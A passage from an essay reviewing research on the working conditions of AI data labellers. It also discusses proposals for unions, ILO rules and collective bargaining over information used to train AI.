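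### Data work since 2021

More recent research supports much of what the Brazilians said. According to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, Oxford's Fairwork project surveyed more than 700 platform workers and found that none of 15 platforms exceeded the "bare minimum" on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Brookings also cites a 2025 Equidem survey of 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya, who reported 60 incidents of psychological harm, including panic attacks and post-traumatic stress disorder. They also reported unpaid overtime and withheld pay. The survey is too small to show how common these problems are across the industry.

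The work can be disturbing even outside social media moderation. Casilli (2025), in *New Report by AFP*, reproduces a news agency's investigation into workers who sorted thousands of crime scene images to train an AI system to write autopsy reports. Such work generally pays a few dollars.

According to *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from the German development agency GIZ, companies send data work to places with high youth unemployment and weak regulation, where people have few alternatives. The research organisation SOMO cites a 2025 press investigation in which people in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale AI said they earned less than the legal minimum wage.

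This work also happens in rich countries. The union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. These workers help build big technology companies' products, but they work for a network of contractors.

The tasks have changed as well. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with more than 50 data workers, nearly all of whom were training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They wrote prompts or judged answers, and some tasks needed specialist knowledge. *Deep Dive*, from the newsletter AI for Social Impact, reports that the recruitment platform Handshake has more than 500,000 users with doctorates and now sells AI training to leading laboratories. Specialists may be able to demand better terms than people who label photographs, because they are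 harder to replace.

Some conditions may have improved. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* includes Appen's statement that it introduced fair pay rates in 2025 and offers access to counselling. The article also describes Brazilians who worked for Meta through Appen and checked claims about politics and devastating floods without adequate training.

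### What unions could bargain over

Dencik (2021), in *Towards Data Justice Unionism?*, wants trade unions to treat data and algorithmic management as questions of social justice. Algorithmic management means using software to allocate, monitor and assess people's work. She does not provide a model contract, but her examples suggest what one might contain:

- The employer could introduce new technology only if the union agreed, and would spend any savings on new jobs elsewhere in the organisation. Some unions already seek such "new technology agreements".
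- Workers could see the data that their employer collects about them and how it uses the data to manage them.
- People whose jobs changed would receive retraining.

She also wants unions to look beyond the workplace and join other movements in challenging, for instance, police surveillance. Her model is unions that campaign on climate change because it harms their members as residents as well as employees.

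Dencik objects to ethics codes because they let the companies that profit from AI define what is wrong with it. These companies tend to find faults in a dataset or an algorithm, for which they can then sell a technical solution. Data protection law has more force, but it treats people mainly as individual citizens and consumers. According to Dencik, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lost its provisions on workers' data in the final stages of drafting. A courier who obtains her own records still cannot change how an app distributes orders, though a union might be able to.

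She is less critical of human rights law, and acknowledges that campaigners in the Netherlands used it to defeat a welfare data system. That case shows that rights can protect people who have no union. But she complains that human rights campaigns have usually neglected collective and economic rights.

Workers like the Brazilians are hard to organise because they work at home for several platforms, often as a side job, and a platform can drop them at any time. Dencik's best evidence concerns Uber drivers in Britain, whose unions successfully challenged their status as self-employed. But these drivers work in the same cities and can go to court in the country where they work. She mentions the hidden workforce behind AI without explaining how a union would reach it. Her closest answer is alliances with other movements, which could bring publicity and money but could not stop the supply of labelled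 data.

Grohmann and Araújo argue that the online groups prove workers "aren't unorganisable", but their evidence is mixed. Group members helped each other with bugs and bank fees, but they also quarrelled over whether people with poor English should take the jobs. Brazilian platform workers generally do not want to become regular employees, so a union that copied British demands might have little appeal.

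Events since then provide evidence for both sides. SOMO notes that one platform used by Google made workers waive their right to collective legal action. It also cites reports from September 2025 that workers improving Google's Gemini models at the contractor GlobalLogic lost their jobs after complaining about pay and conditions. But workers at Covalen in Dublin, which trains AI for Meta, went on strike in January 2026. AI for Social Impact reports that Kenyan data workers have formed a Data Labelers Association, and that content moderators from nine countries launched a global union alliance in 2025.

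Unlike the Brazilians, many of these workers share an employer. Covalen's strikers worked at the company's Dublin offices. Edwin Mwaura, a Kenyan data labeller profiled in WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), has worked for outsourcing firms for most of his eight years in the job. Dencik's proposal therefore looks more practical for outsourced employees than for people who do platform tasks at home.

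International rules could help the second group even before they organise. In *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention*, Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues (2026) address their recommendations to the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work. They recommend paying workers for training and waiting time, and extending human review of rejected tasks to partly finished work. This would help with complaints like Daiana's. They also want to limit the confidentiality agreements that stop workers from talking to each other, which would make it easier to form a union.

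### Bargaining over information

AI companies rely on information from journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users as well as on workers' labour. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that the people who produce this information should bargain collectively over it. Their position paper makes an economic argument but does not test it.

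Vincent and colleagues start from the fact that information costs almost nothing to copy. A newspaper may spend a lot on an investigation, but competition pushes the price of the resulting facts towards zero. Until recently, finding and interpreting information took effort, which limited how much others could gain from it. AI removes much of that effort. When everyone can analyse the same facts, the advantage goes to whoever has the capital to act on them. Vincent and colleagues fear a feedback loop that ends in a "capital singularity", with wealth and information held by very few people.

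Vincent and colleagues propose a solution that resembles Verdegem's data trusts. Producers would pool their rights in organisations that negotiate with AI companies over payment and reporting. A single newspaper that withholds its articles makes little difference to a large model, but a whole industry might. The proposal is close to the data strike that Steinhoff borrowed from Vincent's earlier research, but it adds a negotiator. The main legal obstacle is competition law, because sellers who agree on terms can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore want regulators to declare such bargaining lawful. Negotiators would also need a reliable way to estimate how much a set of data contributes to a model.

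The proposal suits publishers, who have articles to withhold, better than workers who rate advertisements for Appen, because those workers would first have to win rights over their ratings.

It also challenges the data commons that Verdegem and Steinhoff favour. Vincent and colleagues argue that the richest companies are best able to exploit information that is free to everyone, so a commons may strengthen the companies it was supposed to weaken. As a compromise, they suggest that a commons could license its data freely to everyone except the market leaders.
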